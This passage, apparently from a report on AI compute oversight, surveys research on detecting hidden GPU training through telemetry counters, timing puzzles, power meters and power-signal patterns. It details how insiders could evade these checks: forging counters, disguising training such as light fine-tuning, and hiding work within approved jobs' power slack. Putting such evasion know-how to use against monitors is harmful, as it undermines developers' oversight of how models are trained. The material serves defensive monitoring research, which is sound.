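Newer hardware isn't necessarily easier to read. On the GH200, which combines a GPU with an ordinary processor, Yang and colleagues found that the "instant" GPU reading also included the processor and missed 80% of the GPU's activity. There are fewer published tests of AMD's GPUs. *PowerSensor3* (2025) found only a few studies of AMD's built-in sensor, and *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) is, by its own account, among the first to analyse AMD's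 on-chip and off-chip sensors together. External meters are more accurate, but *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that they need dedicated equipment and don't scale easily to large clusters.

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs also keep a running total of the energy they have used, like a household electricity meter. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) subtracts one reading of this total from the next because one-second averages of power can't capture short bursts of inference. The total also helps a checker because a missed reading doesn't lose the energy used in the meantime. Suppose monitoring of one server on the imagined cluster stops for an hour. If its eight GPUs idle at about 70 watts each, the totals should rise by roughly 0.6 kWh, and if they run at 700 watts, by 5.6 kWh. A 5% error doesn't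 matter when the difference is tenfold. But the total restarts from zero when the driver reloads, so a gap that includes a reload needs other evidence.

### Telling a fault from a switched-off monitor

Some gaps in the readings are unavoidable on a large cluster. A GPU can "fall off the bus", meaning the server loses contact with it. Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel (2026), in *When GPUs Fail Quietly*, studied seven such incidents at a computing centre in Göttingen and had complete records for five. Temperature, power and utilisation gave little or no stable warning before some or all of the GPU's readings disappeared. A sudden loss of readings is therefore consistent with a common hardware fault and isn't suspicious in itself.

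The disappearance can be easy to overlook because the monitoring software may keep reporting the rest of the server, or the other GPUs in it, as usual. The Göttingen centre ran a health check on each server every 30 minutes, which took the server out of service if the driver could no longer list every GPU. In one incident in June 2025, the check caught the fault many hours after the readings had vanished. Bidollahkhani and colleagues therefore treat the monitoring system's own behaviour as evidence, including how many readings arrive in each collection and how long the collection takes. On the imagined cluster, the simplest version would be to count the GPUs in every round of readings and investigate any total below 10,000.

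They were looking for faults, not for people hiding work, but the same records help with both. The pattern to expect in each case would be roughly this:

| | GPU fell off the bus | Monitoring program crashed | Someone switched monitoring off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPU's readings | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Driver can list the GPU | No | Yes | Yes |
| GPU can still run jobs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Electricity use during the gap | Falls | Fits the approved job | May be higher than the ledger explains |
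| Traces afterwards | Driver error, failed health check, reset or repair | Crash report, automatic restart | A stop command or a login shortly before |

A GPU that the server can't reach can't do hidden work, so high power readings from an off-chip meter contradict the claim that the GPU was detached. The crash and the deliberate switch-off are harder to tell apart because the GPU works normally in both. One such gap doesn't prove much, but repeated gaps on the same servers, or gaps that coincide with one administrator's shifts, deserve an investigation.

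If the database fills in a missing reading as zero, the GPU looks idle. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026), a study of training efficiency, avoids this by recording which method produced each energy figure and never accepting a zero as a measurement. A compute account could adopt the same rule. If a server on the imagined cluster went unmonitored for a day, its 192 GPU-hours would count as unexplained until someone found other evidence of what it did.

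### Recognising training from nine counters

Even complete and accurate counters wouldn't be enough to show that the team approved to test one model had fine-tuned another, because the hours it used match the hours in the ledger. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether basic counters can distinguish training from other work.

The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the data-centre B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as scientific computing, video processing or cryptocurrency mining. They used NVML to collect nine readings once a second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory used, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. They divided the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for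 each, such as average power, how much it varied and whether it rose and fell regularly. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees (here 400), then classified each window as training or not.

The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It missed about 1% of training and mislabelled 3.06% of windows of other work as training, which would add up to a great many false alarms on a large cluster. The scoring seems fair because no run had windows in both the training data and the test data.

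Reading these counters doesn't measurably slow the GPU. Rahman and Tajdari contrast this with WAVE, an earlier method that uses a much more detailed profiling tool and adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time.

Most of the classifier's statistics describe how the readings change over the window, and this information is necessary. A simpler test measures how much arithmetic a program does for each byte it moves to or from memory. When Rahman and Tajdari applied this test to 286 kinds of non-training work on an H100, 101 fell within the range typical of training.

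The classifier did badly when it was trained on one GPU model and tested on a very different one. When it was trained on a consumer GPU, its accuracy on data-centre GPUs often fell below 50%, which is worse than chance. When it was trained on one data-centre model and tested on another, its accuracy was consistently above 90%. In tests that left out each of the nine models in turn and trained on the other eight, accuracy on the omitted model was 100% in eight cases and over 99% in the other, though these tests used undisguised work. Poor transfer between very different GPUs is unlikely to matter much to an AI developer, which can collect training examples from the GPUs it owns.

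Disguised training is harder to detect. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised ways to make training look like other work, retrained the classifier on them, and tried again, producing 20 families of disguise. To test the classifier on unfamiliar disguises, they trained it on all but one family and tested it on the one left out. Average detection was 95.2% for the first four rounds. Disguises that spread training over several GPUs were the easiest to detect, with at least 99.6% caught.

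In the fifth round, the attacker could examine the classifier's internals. The classifier detected between 43% and 87% of the resulting disguises when it hadn't seen them before, and detection returned to 100% once it had trained on them. The 43% was for a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small part of the model. This is a serious gap for an organisation worried about secret loyalties, because a small fine-tuning job may be enough to instil one. Insiders are also more likely than outsiders to get hold of the classifier, so the organisation should restrict access to it and retrain it often.

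Rahman and Tajdari argue that physics gives detection a lasting advantage. Training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much energy as inference on the same number, because training includes a backward pass. Someone can spread that energy out or do less training, but can't avoid using it. This is right, but counters don't show how many tokens a GPU processed, so a checker who sees only high energy use can't tell a little training from a lot of inference. The ledger's daily token figures for inference services would make the argument much stronger, because the checker could work out how much energy each service should have needed.

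The experiments also leave out much of what a real developer does. They used no more than eight GPUs at a time, all in one machine, and trained models of up to 70 billion parameters. They didn't include inference services with many simultaneous users or large data-processing jobs. The classifier also only identifies whether a GPU is training, so it wouldn't detect private inference on a server approved for inference, or training of the wrong model under an approval for training.

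The result also depends on Rahman and Tajdari's assumption that the person hiding the work can't switch off the counter readings, change them or substitute false ones. An ordinary researcher who can run programs but has no host access normally couldn't do any of this. Someone with host access could, unless the hardware prevented tampering. Rahman and Tajdari say a working system would need a protected way to read the counters, hardware signatures that stop anyone replaying old readings, and proof that the monitoring program hasn't been altered.

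Current GPUs don't guarantee this. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026), even the H100 has no built-in sealed log, and someone with privileged access to the host can reset, forge or suppress its counters. So 98.2% is a reasonable guide to catching researchers, with the exceptions above, but not administrators.

### Timing puzzles when no counter is trustworthy

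Monfared and colleagues consider what a checker could still learn if someone had altered both the server and the GPU. They propose sending the GPU a puzzle instead of relying on its own report of how busy it is. The puzzle contains a fresh random number, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The checker verifies the answer and times how long it takes to arrive. If the GPU is also running a model, it has less capacity for the puzzle, so the answer should arrive late.

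They tested four kinds of puzzle:

| Puzzle | What the GPU has to do | What it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash search | Try inputs until one produces a hash below a set target | General processing and memory |
| Repeated squaring | Square a very large number over and over, where each step needs the previous result | Ordinary processing cores |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiply large random matrices | Tensor cores, which do most AI work |
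| Memory check | Compute a hash using random data already stored in GPU memory | Whether the data is still there |

How long the hash search takes depends on luck. If a GPU tries R inputs a second and each succeeds with probability p, the search takes 1/(R × p) seconds on average, with a standard deviation about as large. Averaging over n puzzles divides the standard deviation by √n. After 20 puzzles it is still about 22% of the average time, and the checker would need around 400 puzzles to be reasonably sure of noticing a 10% slowdown. The time for repeated squaring is much more predictable.

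To check the matrix puzzle without repeating the full multiplication, the checker picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and compares A × (B × r) with C × r, where C is the GPU's answer for A × B. For n × n matrices, this takes on the order of n² operations instead of n³. Each round catches a wrong answer at least half the time, so the five rounds that Monfared and colleagues used would miss a wrong answer with a probability of at most 1 in 32.

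In their tests, language models running on the same GPU slowed the puzzles down, and larger models generally slowed them more. The hash search and repeated squaring ran on a T4, an older and much weaker data-centre GPU, and the matrix puzzle and memory check ran on an H100. The memory check filled 60 GB of the H100's memory with random data, and the reply took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data had moved to the server's main memory. A 72-billion-parameter model needed so much memory that it pushed some of the data out, and the resulting delay revealed that the model was running.

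The first three puzzles have to run continuously, and they noticeably increased power draw, used GPU memory and slowed the model alongside them. The memory check runs only at random moments, up to two minutes apart in the tests, and had almost no effect on power or speed. But it permanently occupies a large part of the GPU's memory, which most approved jobs couldn't spare.

These experiments show that hidden work can cause a measurable delay even when every counter is suspect, but not how reliably a checker could detect that work. Monfared and colleagues didn't set thresholds or measure how often the method would raise a false alarm or miss a busy GPU, and they describe the results as indicators, not proof. A checker also can't tell from a late reply whether the GPU is doing hidden or approved work.

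The best use inside an organisation is therefore probably on GPUs that should be idle. The imagined cluster reports 14,000 GPU-hours a day as idle, and puzzles there wouldn't slow down anyone's job. The memory check would suit this better than the continuous puzzles, which would make idle GPUs draw as much power as busy ones and spoil the electricity meter evidence. The method can identify the model of GPU that replied but can't distinguish two GPUs of the same model, so a free GPU could answer for a busy one. To prevent this, the checker would need to challenge all the idle GPUs at once. The checker would also need to fill more than 60 GB of an H100's 80 GB of memory, because a small language model could fit in the remaining 20.

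## How much hidden computing a power meter can rule out

If an administrator falsifies a GPU's power reading, an off-chip meter still registers the electricity the GPU uses. How much the meter reveals depends mainly on how many other machines share it and on whether the hidden job runs on a server that should be idle or alongside approved work.

### From the building's supply to the GPU

Electricity arrives at a data centre at a higher voltage than computers can use. Transformers lower the voltage, batteries bridge short power cuts, and switchboards divide the supply among groups of racks. Each rack has power distribution units (PDUs), which work like large socket strips and often contain meters. Power supplies in each server then convert alternating current to direct current, and circuits near the GPUs lower the voltage again.

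A meter measures all the power drawn downstream of it, so a building meter includes the cooling. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) expresses this overhead as the building's total electricity divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. *Revealing Power, Energy and Thermal Dynamics of a 200PF Pre-Exascale Supercomputer* (Shin, Oles and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a year of records from Summit, a 4,626-server machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Summit's PUE averaged 1.11 over the year and 1.22 in summer, when the cooling plant needed chilled water. The machine drew 5 to 6 MW on average, so the higher summer PUE added roughly 600 kW without any extra computing.

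Some power also turns into heat during conversion. *A Digital Twin Framework for Liquid-cooled Supercomputers as Demonstrated at Exascale* (2024) reports that these losses averaged 1.14 MW, or 6.74%, on Frontier, a newer Oak Ridge supercomputer, and reached 1.8 MW. *Emissions and energy efficiency on large-scale high performance computing facilities* (2023) estimates that network switches, coolant pumps, storage and the cabinets' own overheads account for about 14% of the load on ARCHER2, the UK's national supercomputer. The coolant units and storage there draw the same power whether the servers are idle or busy, so a checker could subtract that power fairly easily.

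Even a meter on a single server measures more than its GPUs. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, note that in Nvidia's eight-GPU servers the meter also covers 12 fan modules, ordinary processors, memory and network cards. Only a probe on each GPU's own power cable would exclude all of these, and the imagined cluster would need 10,000 probes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, expect that meters outsiders could add to an existing site and protect from tampering would usually sit at the rack or the building's power input.

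### Do the servers add up to the building?

Shin and colleagues compared the total power reported by Summit's servers with readings from meters on the main switchboards. The two differed by 11% on average. The switchboard meters should have read higher, because cables and converters lose power on the way to the servers, but they read about 129 kW lower on average. Some of the sensors must therefore have been wrong by more than the losses. The server readings are a likely source of the error, since each was a 500-microsecond snapshot taken once a second, and small errors could accumulate across thousands of servers.

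However, the gap stayed close to its average at each switchboard, and the rises and falls in the two sets of readings matched in timing and size. A checker could therefore measure the usual gap, subtract it and look for changes. The average gap varied slightly between switchboards, so each would need its own correction.

On Sierra, another US supercomputer, the servers recorded less energy than the wall-mounted meters, each of which covered 360 servers. *Understanding Power and Energy Utilization in Large Scale Production Physics Simulation Codes* (2022) put power-supply and other losses at 15%, plus 15 watts per server for network switches. The correction from one machine can't be reused on another.

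A computer model of the building doesn't remove the problem either. The simulation in the Frontier study differed from the measured power by 2.1% at idle, 3.1% at peak and 4.7% during a standard benchmark.

An organisation can work out its own correction by running two sets of meters side by side. *Green500* (2026) describes how the operators of an 80-server cluster did this to enter a ranking of supercomputers by energy efficiency. They used the rack PDUs for one entry. For a stricter entry, they installed meters on the power rails above the racks and kept the PDU readings running to compare the two.

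### Sixteen servers booked as idle

Suppose the imagined cluster's unexplained power draw comes from 16 servers that the ledger lists as idle while an administrator trains a model on them. If a busy server draws about 6 kW more than an idle one, the 16 servers add about 96 kW.

Measurements support the 6 kW. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, used rack PDUs to meter a server with eight H100 GPUs at Brookhaven National Laboratory:

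| What the server was doing | Median power |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.86 kW |
| Training an image classifier in small batches | 4.68 kW |
| Training the same classifier in large batches | 6.26 kW |
| Training a 13-billion-parameter language model | 7.92 kW |
| Stress test of GPUs and ordinary processors together | 8.43 kW |

Training the language model took 6.06 kW more per server than idling, so 16 servers would add 97 kW. The table below shows how that increase would look when measured at different places. It assumes that the 1,125 approved servers all draw 7.92 kW and that the other 125 should be idle. It also assumes a PUE of 1.11 and five switchboards, as at Summit, and five servers to a rack, as at Brookhaven. It leaves out switches and storage.

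| Where the meter is | Reading if the 16 are idle | Reading if the 16 are training | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building supply | 10,150 kW | 10,260 kW | 1% |
| Switchboard that feeds all 16 | 1,830 kW | 1,930 kW | 5% |
| Rack of five servers, all among the 16 | 9.3 kW | 39.6 kW | 326% |
| One of the 16 servers | 1.86 kW | 7.92 kW | 326% |

On a meter at the building's supply, a rise in PUE from 1.11 to 1.12 would add 91 kW and look almost the same as the hidden job. Summit's summer PUE differed from its yearly average by eleven times as much. Approved work could also hide the job, because the total wouldn't change if 16 other servers finished early. The hidden 97 kW is smaller than the average gap at Summit, but that gap was stable, so a switchboard meter might work after careful correction.

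The hidden job is easy to detect at the rack. Even in a rack with four approved training servers and only one that should be idle, running the job on the idle server raises the power reading from 33.5 kW to 39.6 kW, or 18%. Some PDUs meter each socket, so the five servers' power draws don't have to be separated from a combined reading.

An administrator could run a lighter job to be less visible. Training the image classifier with small batches drew only 2.82 kW more than the idle server, but Latif and colleagues found that it took five times as long and used four times as much energy as training with large batches. The small-batch job more than doubled the server's idle draw, so a rack meter would probably reveal it.

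A checker also needs realistic power figures for approved servers. The manufacturer rates this type of server at 10.2 kW. If a checker allowed every approved server its full rating, the 1,125 servers would have about 2.6 MW of unused allowance, enough to hide more than 400 training servers from the building meter. Newkirk and colleagues found that even heavy training averaged no more than 76% of the rating. Estimates based on ratings were wrong by 27–37%, while their own model, which predicts a server's power from the number of operations it performs, was wrong by about 11%. For a training server, 11% is nearly 0.9 kW, so the ledger's expected range should come from a metered trial run where possible.

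Where the meter is placed also matters for small jobs. The 29 GPU-hour fine-tuning job would raise one server's draw by about 6 kW. That is 0.06% of the building's load, but it would take a rack of five idle servers from 9.3 kW to 15.4 kW. If the same job ran on a server with approved work, the checker would already expect high power and would have to estimate how much extra computing could fit within the expected draw.

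### Why one reading fits many workloads

Compute accounting needs an estimate of total computing. Baker and colleagues describe estimating it from power meters as an unsolved technical problem. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate how much uncertainty such an estimate leaves.

They imagine an inspector checking an operator who may cheat. The inspector trusts the meter and has some separate way to confirm that the declared work ran. The operator controls everything else about the machine. The energy that it uses over any period is:

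Energy = operations × cost per operation + overhead

Overhead is the electricity the machine uses even when it isn't computing, for example on cooling and leakage through its circuits. The energy per operation varies, because chips use energy when their transistors switch and different calculations switch different numbers of them. So the inspector can't count operations just by subtracting the overhead from the metered energy and dividing the rest by a fixed energy per operation.

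Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy used per operation in matrix multiplications on an A100. Multiplying 32-bit numbers chosen to flip as many bits as possible used the most, at 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Multiplying 8-bit zeros used the least, at 0.786 picojoules, about 25 times less. Most of the difference came from the number format, which changed the energy by a factor of 13.5. The data values changed it by a factor of 1.88, and the location of the data in memory by only 1.04. Clock speed also matters, because a faster clock needs a higher voltage, but the computing centre didn't let them control it, so they assumed a factor of about 1.5 from device physics.

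A reading of 100 joules above overhead could represent 5 trillion of the higher-energy operations or 127 trillion of the lower-energy ones. A better meter could not distinguish the two cases, because both use the same energy.

To find how much an operator could hide, split the operations into declared and hidden work:

Energy = declared operations × their cost + hidden operations × their cost + overhead

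The inspector can object only if the reading is higher than honest work could explain. The highest honest reading is the declared work at its highest cost, plus the highest overhead. An operator who wants to hide something does the declared work as cheaply as possible and keeps the overhead low. The energy this saves can then pay for hidden operations, without raising the total above the inspector's threshold:

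Most hidden operations = (range of declared cost × declared operations + range of overhead) ÷ lowest cost of a hidden operation

Hidden work is limited by capacity as well as energy, because it has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. A faster number format fits more operations into that time. The A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit numbers.

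Kimpson and colleagues express both limits as a share of what the machine could do if it ran the declared kind of work at full speed for the whole period:

Energy limit = h × (a − b) ÷ c + d ÷ (c × F)

Capacity limit = (1 − h) × g

The most that anyone could hide is the smaller of the two. These are the values for declared 16-bit work and hidden 8-bit work on an A100:

| Letter | Meaning | Value |
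| --- | --- | --- |
| h | Share of capacity that the declared work uses | Chosen by the operator |
| a | Highest cost of a declared operation | 2.19 pJ |
| b | Lowest cost of a declared operation | 1.10 pJ |
| c | Lowest cost of a hidden operation | 0.51 pJ |
| d | Range of overhead power | 41.2 W |
| F | Top speed in the declared format | 312 trillion operations a second |
| g | Speed of the hidden format relative to the declared one | 2 |

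For example, suppose the declared work uses 42% of the GPU's capacity for one second, which is 131 trillion operations. These could use 287 joules or as little as 144, so running them at the lower figure frees 143 joules. The range of possible overhead adds another 41. The resulting 184 joules could power about 361 trillion hidden operations at 0.51 picojoules each. The GPU could fit them into the remaining 58% of the second, when it can do 362 trillion 8-bit operations. The hidden operations would then total 1.16 times the number of 16-bit operations the GPU could do in the whole second.

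Declared work helps conceal hidden computing but also takes up time that hidden computing would need. With no declared work, the energy limit is 0.26, which comes entirely from uncertainty about the overhead. When declared work uses 80% of capacity, the capacity limit reduces the hidden share to 0.40, and at 100% there is no room for hidden computing.

### What the A100 tests showed

The figure of 1.16 is the worst case over all levels of declared work. It assumes that the inspector has confirmed the declared number format but knows nothing else. It also assumes that the operator can run both the declared and hidden work with the least energy and the lowest overhead, all at once, which may be impossible on a real GPU. When Kimpson and colleagues replaced Nvidia's published top speeds with the speeds their own programs reached, the worst case fell to 0.91.

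They also tested how much computing they could hide by running two jobs that did the same number of declared operations in a ten-second window. The honest job used data that took more energy to process, then sat idle. The cheating job used data that took less energy and used the savings to run hidden 8-bit operations. They counted the cheating job as undetected if its energy stayed below the honest job's average plus three standard deviations. The largest hidden load that passed was 41% of declared capacity, with declared work using 21.6%. Its highest-energy repeat was within 0.86% of the threshold.

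This shows the problem isn't only theoretical. But the hidden operations used 0.54 picojoules each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros, so the test doesn't show that anyone could hide a useful model on that scale.

A real meter on a power cable would probably do worse than these figures, because it would also pick up cooling and conversion losses, which would widen the range of overhead. Kimpson and colleagues assumed a perfect meter and took their readings from the GPU's own energy counter, which they trusted as a laboratory instrument. They also tested only one model of GPU, and a dishonest operator who could vary the GPU's clock speed might find ways to run both kinds of work with less energy.

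### Which restrictions help most

The worst case falls as the inspector learns more or can rule out some kinds of hidden work. Each row below keeps the conditions in the rows above it:

| Added restriction | Largest hidden share | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declared number format confirmed | 1.16 | The declared work really ran in that format |
| Declared work re-run to measure its cost | 0.34 | Clock speed is known, and the two sets of hardware differ by no more than 0.05 pJ per operation |
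| Hidden work resembles a real neural network | 0.071 | It costs at least as much per operation as the two examples tested |
| GPU already has a program loaded | 0.059 | Its overhead can't be that of a cold, unused card |

Re-running the declared work removes most of the doubt about its energy use, but only if the inspector knows what clock speed the operator used. Otherwise, the limit stays at about 1, and Kimpson and colleagues say a dishonest operator could subvert any method verifiers currently have of observing the clock speed. The 0.05-picojoule figure is also an assumption, based on three more A100s whose energy use agreed with the original's to within 2–3%. If the inspector had to use a different manufacturer's hardware and the difference were 0.2 picojoules, the limit would be about 0.54.

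Restricting hidden work to useful computing makes such a large difference because multiplying zeros uses little energy but does no useful work. Kimpson and colleagues took one layer of a trained language model, Pythia-6.9B, converted it to 8-bit numbers and ran it on real text. Each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, about five times as much as multiplying zeros. Entering that figure in the formula without re-running the declared work gives a limit of about 0.40, so the restriction alone helps nearly as much as re-running does. However, this limit assumes that the hidden job uses at least that much energy per operation, and someone might find useful work that uses less.

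If the hidden work must use 16-bit numbers, which is likely for someone training a frontier model, the worst case falls from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 after re-running. Kimpson and colleagues don't combine this restriction with the lower rows, because it replaces the same figure in the calculation as the neural-network restriction.

Uncertainty about overhead accounts for about 70% of the final limit of 0.059. An idle GPU drew up to 96 watts just after heavy work, compared with 63 watts for a card not yet used. A direct, trustworthy reading of the overhead would lower the limit to 0.030.

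### What this means for one insider

Kimpson and colleagues analyse an operator who controls the whole machine, so applying these limits to one insider is an inference. They also test one GPU at a time, and they don't offer a version for many GPUs because the operator could spread the declared work across them in different ways. Multiplying 0.059 by the imagined cluster's 10,000 GPUs therefore wouldn't give a reliable estimate of what someone could hide there.

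An insider using servers that should be idle has the least cover, because there is no declared work and only the uncertain overhead remains. On an A100 this gives 0.26 for zeros and about 0.05 for operations like those in the Pythia test. An insider could still spread a job thinly across the imagined cluster, where the equivalent of about 73 servers are reported idle. If a checker ignored anything up to 10% above normal idle power, those servers could draw an extra 13.6 kW in total, as much as just over two training servers. Such a job would be slow and inefficient, but it could still do a useful amount of fine-tuning. Learning each server's usual idle power would let the checker use a smaller tolerance.

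Hiding work in a colleague's approved job gives an insider more cover but less control. The insider can't choose data that takes less power to process, so they have to use whatever gap exists between the job's expected and actual power. The hidden work would also take GPU time from the approved job, and the colleague might notice the slowdown. The worst-case figures therefore probably overstate how much an insider could hide this way.

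An insider hiding work in their own approved job comes closest to the situation in the paper, because one person controls both the declared and the hidden work. The approval described earlier covered 64 GPUs for 48 hours, or 3,072 GPU-hours. Even the tightest limit, 0.059, would leave room for about 181 GPU-hours of hidden work at full speed. The small fine-tuning job needs only about 12 at full speed, since the estimate of 29 assumed 40% utilisation. The comparison is rough because the 0.059 comes from 8-bit work on A100s, and fine-tuning normally uses more demanding formats. But the available room is about fifteen times what the job needs, so a power total is very unlikely to rule out a small job hidden this way.

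An organisation checking its own GPUs has some advantages over an inspector from a rival state. It can meter a job's trial run on the same model of GPU, and it can require a fixed clock speed. Both would help narrow the range of power readings that an approved job could produce. But an administrator with host access could later change the clock speed, so the organisation would need a way to check it that doesn't depend on that person.

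Separate server meters would also help against an insider. When an honest job uses less power than the checker allows, it creates slack. With only a building meter, the slack from hundreds of honest jobs adds up, and an insider can use it on a few servers without touching those jobs. Separate meters would limit the insider to the slack on the servers where the hidden work runs.

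## Recognising undeclared work from the shape of the power draw

A small undeclared job can easily go unnoticed in a power total if it runs during another job's approved hours. But a meter that takes readings often enough also records when the power rises and falls, and different kinds of computing produce different patterns. A checker could use these patterns to question a job even if its hours and energy use look right.

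### Why training has a beat

Each training step runs a forward pass and a backward pass, then ends with an optimiser update that adjusts the weights. The two passes keep the GPU's arithmetic units busy, but the update mostly reads and writes weights in memory, so memory speed limits it and the power draw dips briefly. Inference has neither a backward pass nor an update.

Training on many GPUs adds a much larger power swing. Each GPU works on different examples, and they must combine their corrections before the next step, so they all compute and then pause to communicate at nearly the same time. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for rack hardware that smooths these swings, an H100's power falls by about 80% within milliseconds when the pause begins. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the total swing at 66.7 MW for a cluster of 100,000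 H100s. At that rate, the imagined cluster's power would swing by about 6.7 MW if all its GPUs trained one model.

The cycle often repeats about once a second, but the same paper cites measurements of production jobs with cycles lasting from one second to tens of seconds. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models how AI data centres affect the electricity grid and assumes that computing fills 55–80% of each cycle.

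A single GPU has no other GPUs to wait for. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on one A100, the GPU's power draw changed by only about 0.4% over each step. The GPUs in an eight-GPU server exchange data over very fast links, so the power draw of a small fine-tuning job on one server probably changes less over each step than that of a large training run.

### Why inference usually lacks it

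Inference has two main phases. In prefill, the model reads the prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, limited mainly by memory speed. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the power draw of a small Llama model on an AMD GPU. Prefill took about one second and decode about two, and the pattern of power draw differed greatly between them.

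A busy service handles many requests at once, and its software adds new requests and removes finished ones at every step. Because the requests arrive at unrelated times, the rises and falls in their power draw combine into irregular noise.

Some inference has a regular cycle, though. Servers that only read prompts may repeat the same passes at even intervals when the load is steady, and so may servers working through a large batch of stored questions. AI developers run batches like this to evaluate their models, so a legitimate evaluation could look like training.

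The power draw of training can also lose its regular swings for innocent reasons. Some operators smooth them out because large swings can destabilise the grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a program that runs meaningless calculations on each GPU and backs off when the real job needs the hardware. The program can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU. It removed the training swings completely and slowed the real job by less than 3%.

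If an operator smooths the power with batteries or other storage, a checker can put a meter between the storage and the GPUs. This won't help with software smoothing, because the extra work happens on the GPU itself. The ledger should therefore record which jobs use smoothing, so that a checker doesn't draw conclusions from a missing beat.

### Identifying supercomputer jobs by their power

Researchers were identifying programs by their power use before anyone proposed it for AI. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) were concerned about misuse of scientific computers, citing cryptocurrency mining on NSF-funded machines. Working at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in 2015–2017, they put one sensor on the power supply to a rack of 36 servers and recorded the current 120 times a second. They ran 12 scientific test programs 50 times each and trained a random forest to tell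 them apart.

Two programs were too short to score. Of the other ten, the method identified three perfectly and did well on three more. It recognised only 3% of the samples from one program, which it confused with others that had a similar pattern. It also mislabelled some samples from most other programs as a short sorting program, so only 17% of the samples it gave that label were correct.

Racks usually run several jobs at once, so Copos and Peisert simulated this by adding recordings together. Accuracy fell as they added more, but their method still recognised one demanding program among ten others, with precision and recall of about 93%. This is encouraging for rack meters, though the servers had no GPUs and nobody tried to fool the method. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) later released monitoring records from known jobs, mostly AI work, so other researchers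 could develop similar methods.

### A current probe on one GPU

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings at about 10 million readings a second.

The recordings covered 17 open-weight language models and 25 non-AI workloads, one of which was an idle GPU. The models had 4 to 21 billion parameters, and each was recorded during inference and three forms of training. A random forest first separated AI work from other work, and then training from inference. Its 30 features described the shape of the signal regardless of its size.

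The method was 97% accurate on models that were new to it, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common category. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the optimiser update was the most recognisable part of training. Accuracy was still 95% when they cut the sampling rate to about 38,000 readings a second, so a cheaper instrument might be enough. But at 97% accuracy, the method would still give about 300 wrong answers every five seconds across the imagined cluster, so a checker would have to wait for repeated flags before acting.

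Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They trained the classifier on three disguises and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each one. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48–88% for the other, a light form of fine-tuning mixed with other work. Adding a test for the brief dip in power during the optimiser update raised this to at least 98%. They set this test's threshold to raise no false alarms on their honest recordings, but it did raise some when they held part of those recordings back for testing.

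The disguises reduced training throughput by 28–69% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. This would be a serious problem for someone training a frontier model, but much less so for an insider with a small job. At the largest reduction, the 29 GPU-hour fine-tuning job would take about 94 GPU-hours, or half a day on one server.

The study used one GPU, so it doesn't show how well the method works on others. Its inference recordings covered only prefill, but a chatbot spends much of its time on decode.

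### Following the beat at a building's meter

One meter on a building's power supply would be much cheaper than a probe on every GPU. In a study separate from their work on energy limits, Kimpson and colleagues tested whether such a meter could reveal a large training run at a site that should mainly be doing inference. Measurements of real sites are proprietary, so they simulated the power draw. One main job used 90% of the site's computing power, and four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The main job was either training, simulated with Ko and Zhu's model, or inference, simulated with a model that Kimpson and colleagues built and haven't checked against measurements.

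The frequency of the power swings in a real training run drifts, because one overheated GPU or congested link slows all the other GPUs. A test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of simulated runs when the frequency was steady, but only 23% when it wandered by 0.4 cycles a second. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a signal as its frequency changes.

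The method cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping slices and measures the strength of each frequency in each slice. It then finds the path through the slices with the highest score:

Score = (total contrast along the path − total jumps between slices) ÷ number of slices

Contrast is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the power at the chosen frequency and the median power across the band. Each jump in frequency lowers the score by one point for every sixteenth of a cycle per second. A real beat scores well because it stands out in every slice and its frequency changes slowly. In random noise, the strongest frequency jumps around from slice to slice, so the penalties cancel much of the contrast.

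Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of five-minute recordings without a main training job would trigger a detection. At that setting, the method detected every undisguised run that drifted by up to 0.4 cycles a second, and 96% of those at the largest drift they tested.

The meter needed to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. A longer average removes the beat, as this formula shows:

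Share of the swing that remains = sin(π × f × t) ÷ (π × f × t)

If power draw rises and falls once a second, a half-second average keeps 64% of the swing. A one-second average keeps none of it, because each reading covers a whole cycle. In the simulation, detection fell to 32% with a one-second average.

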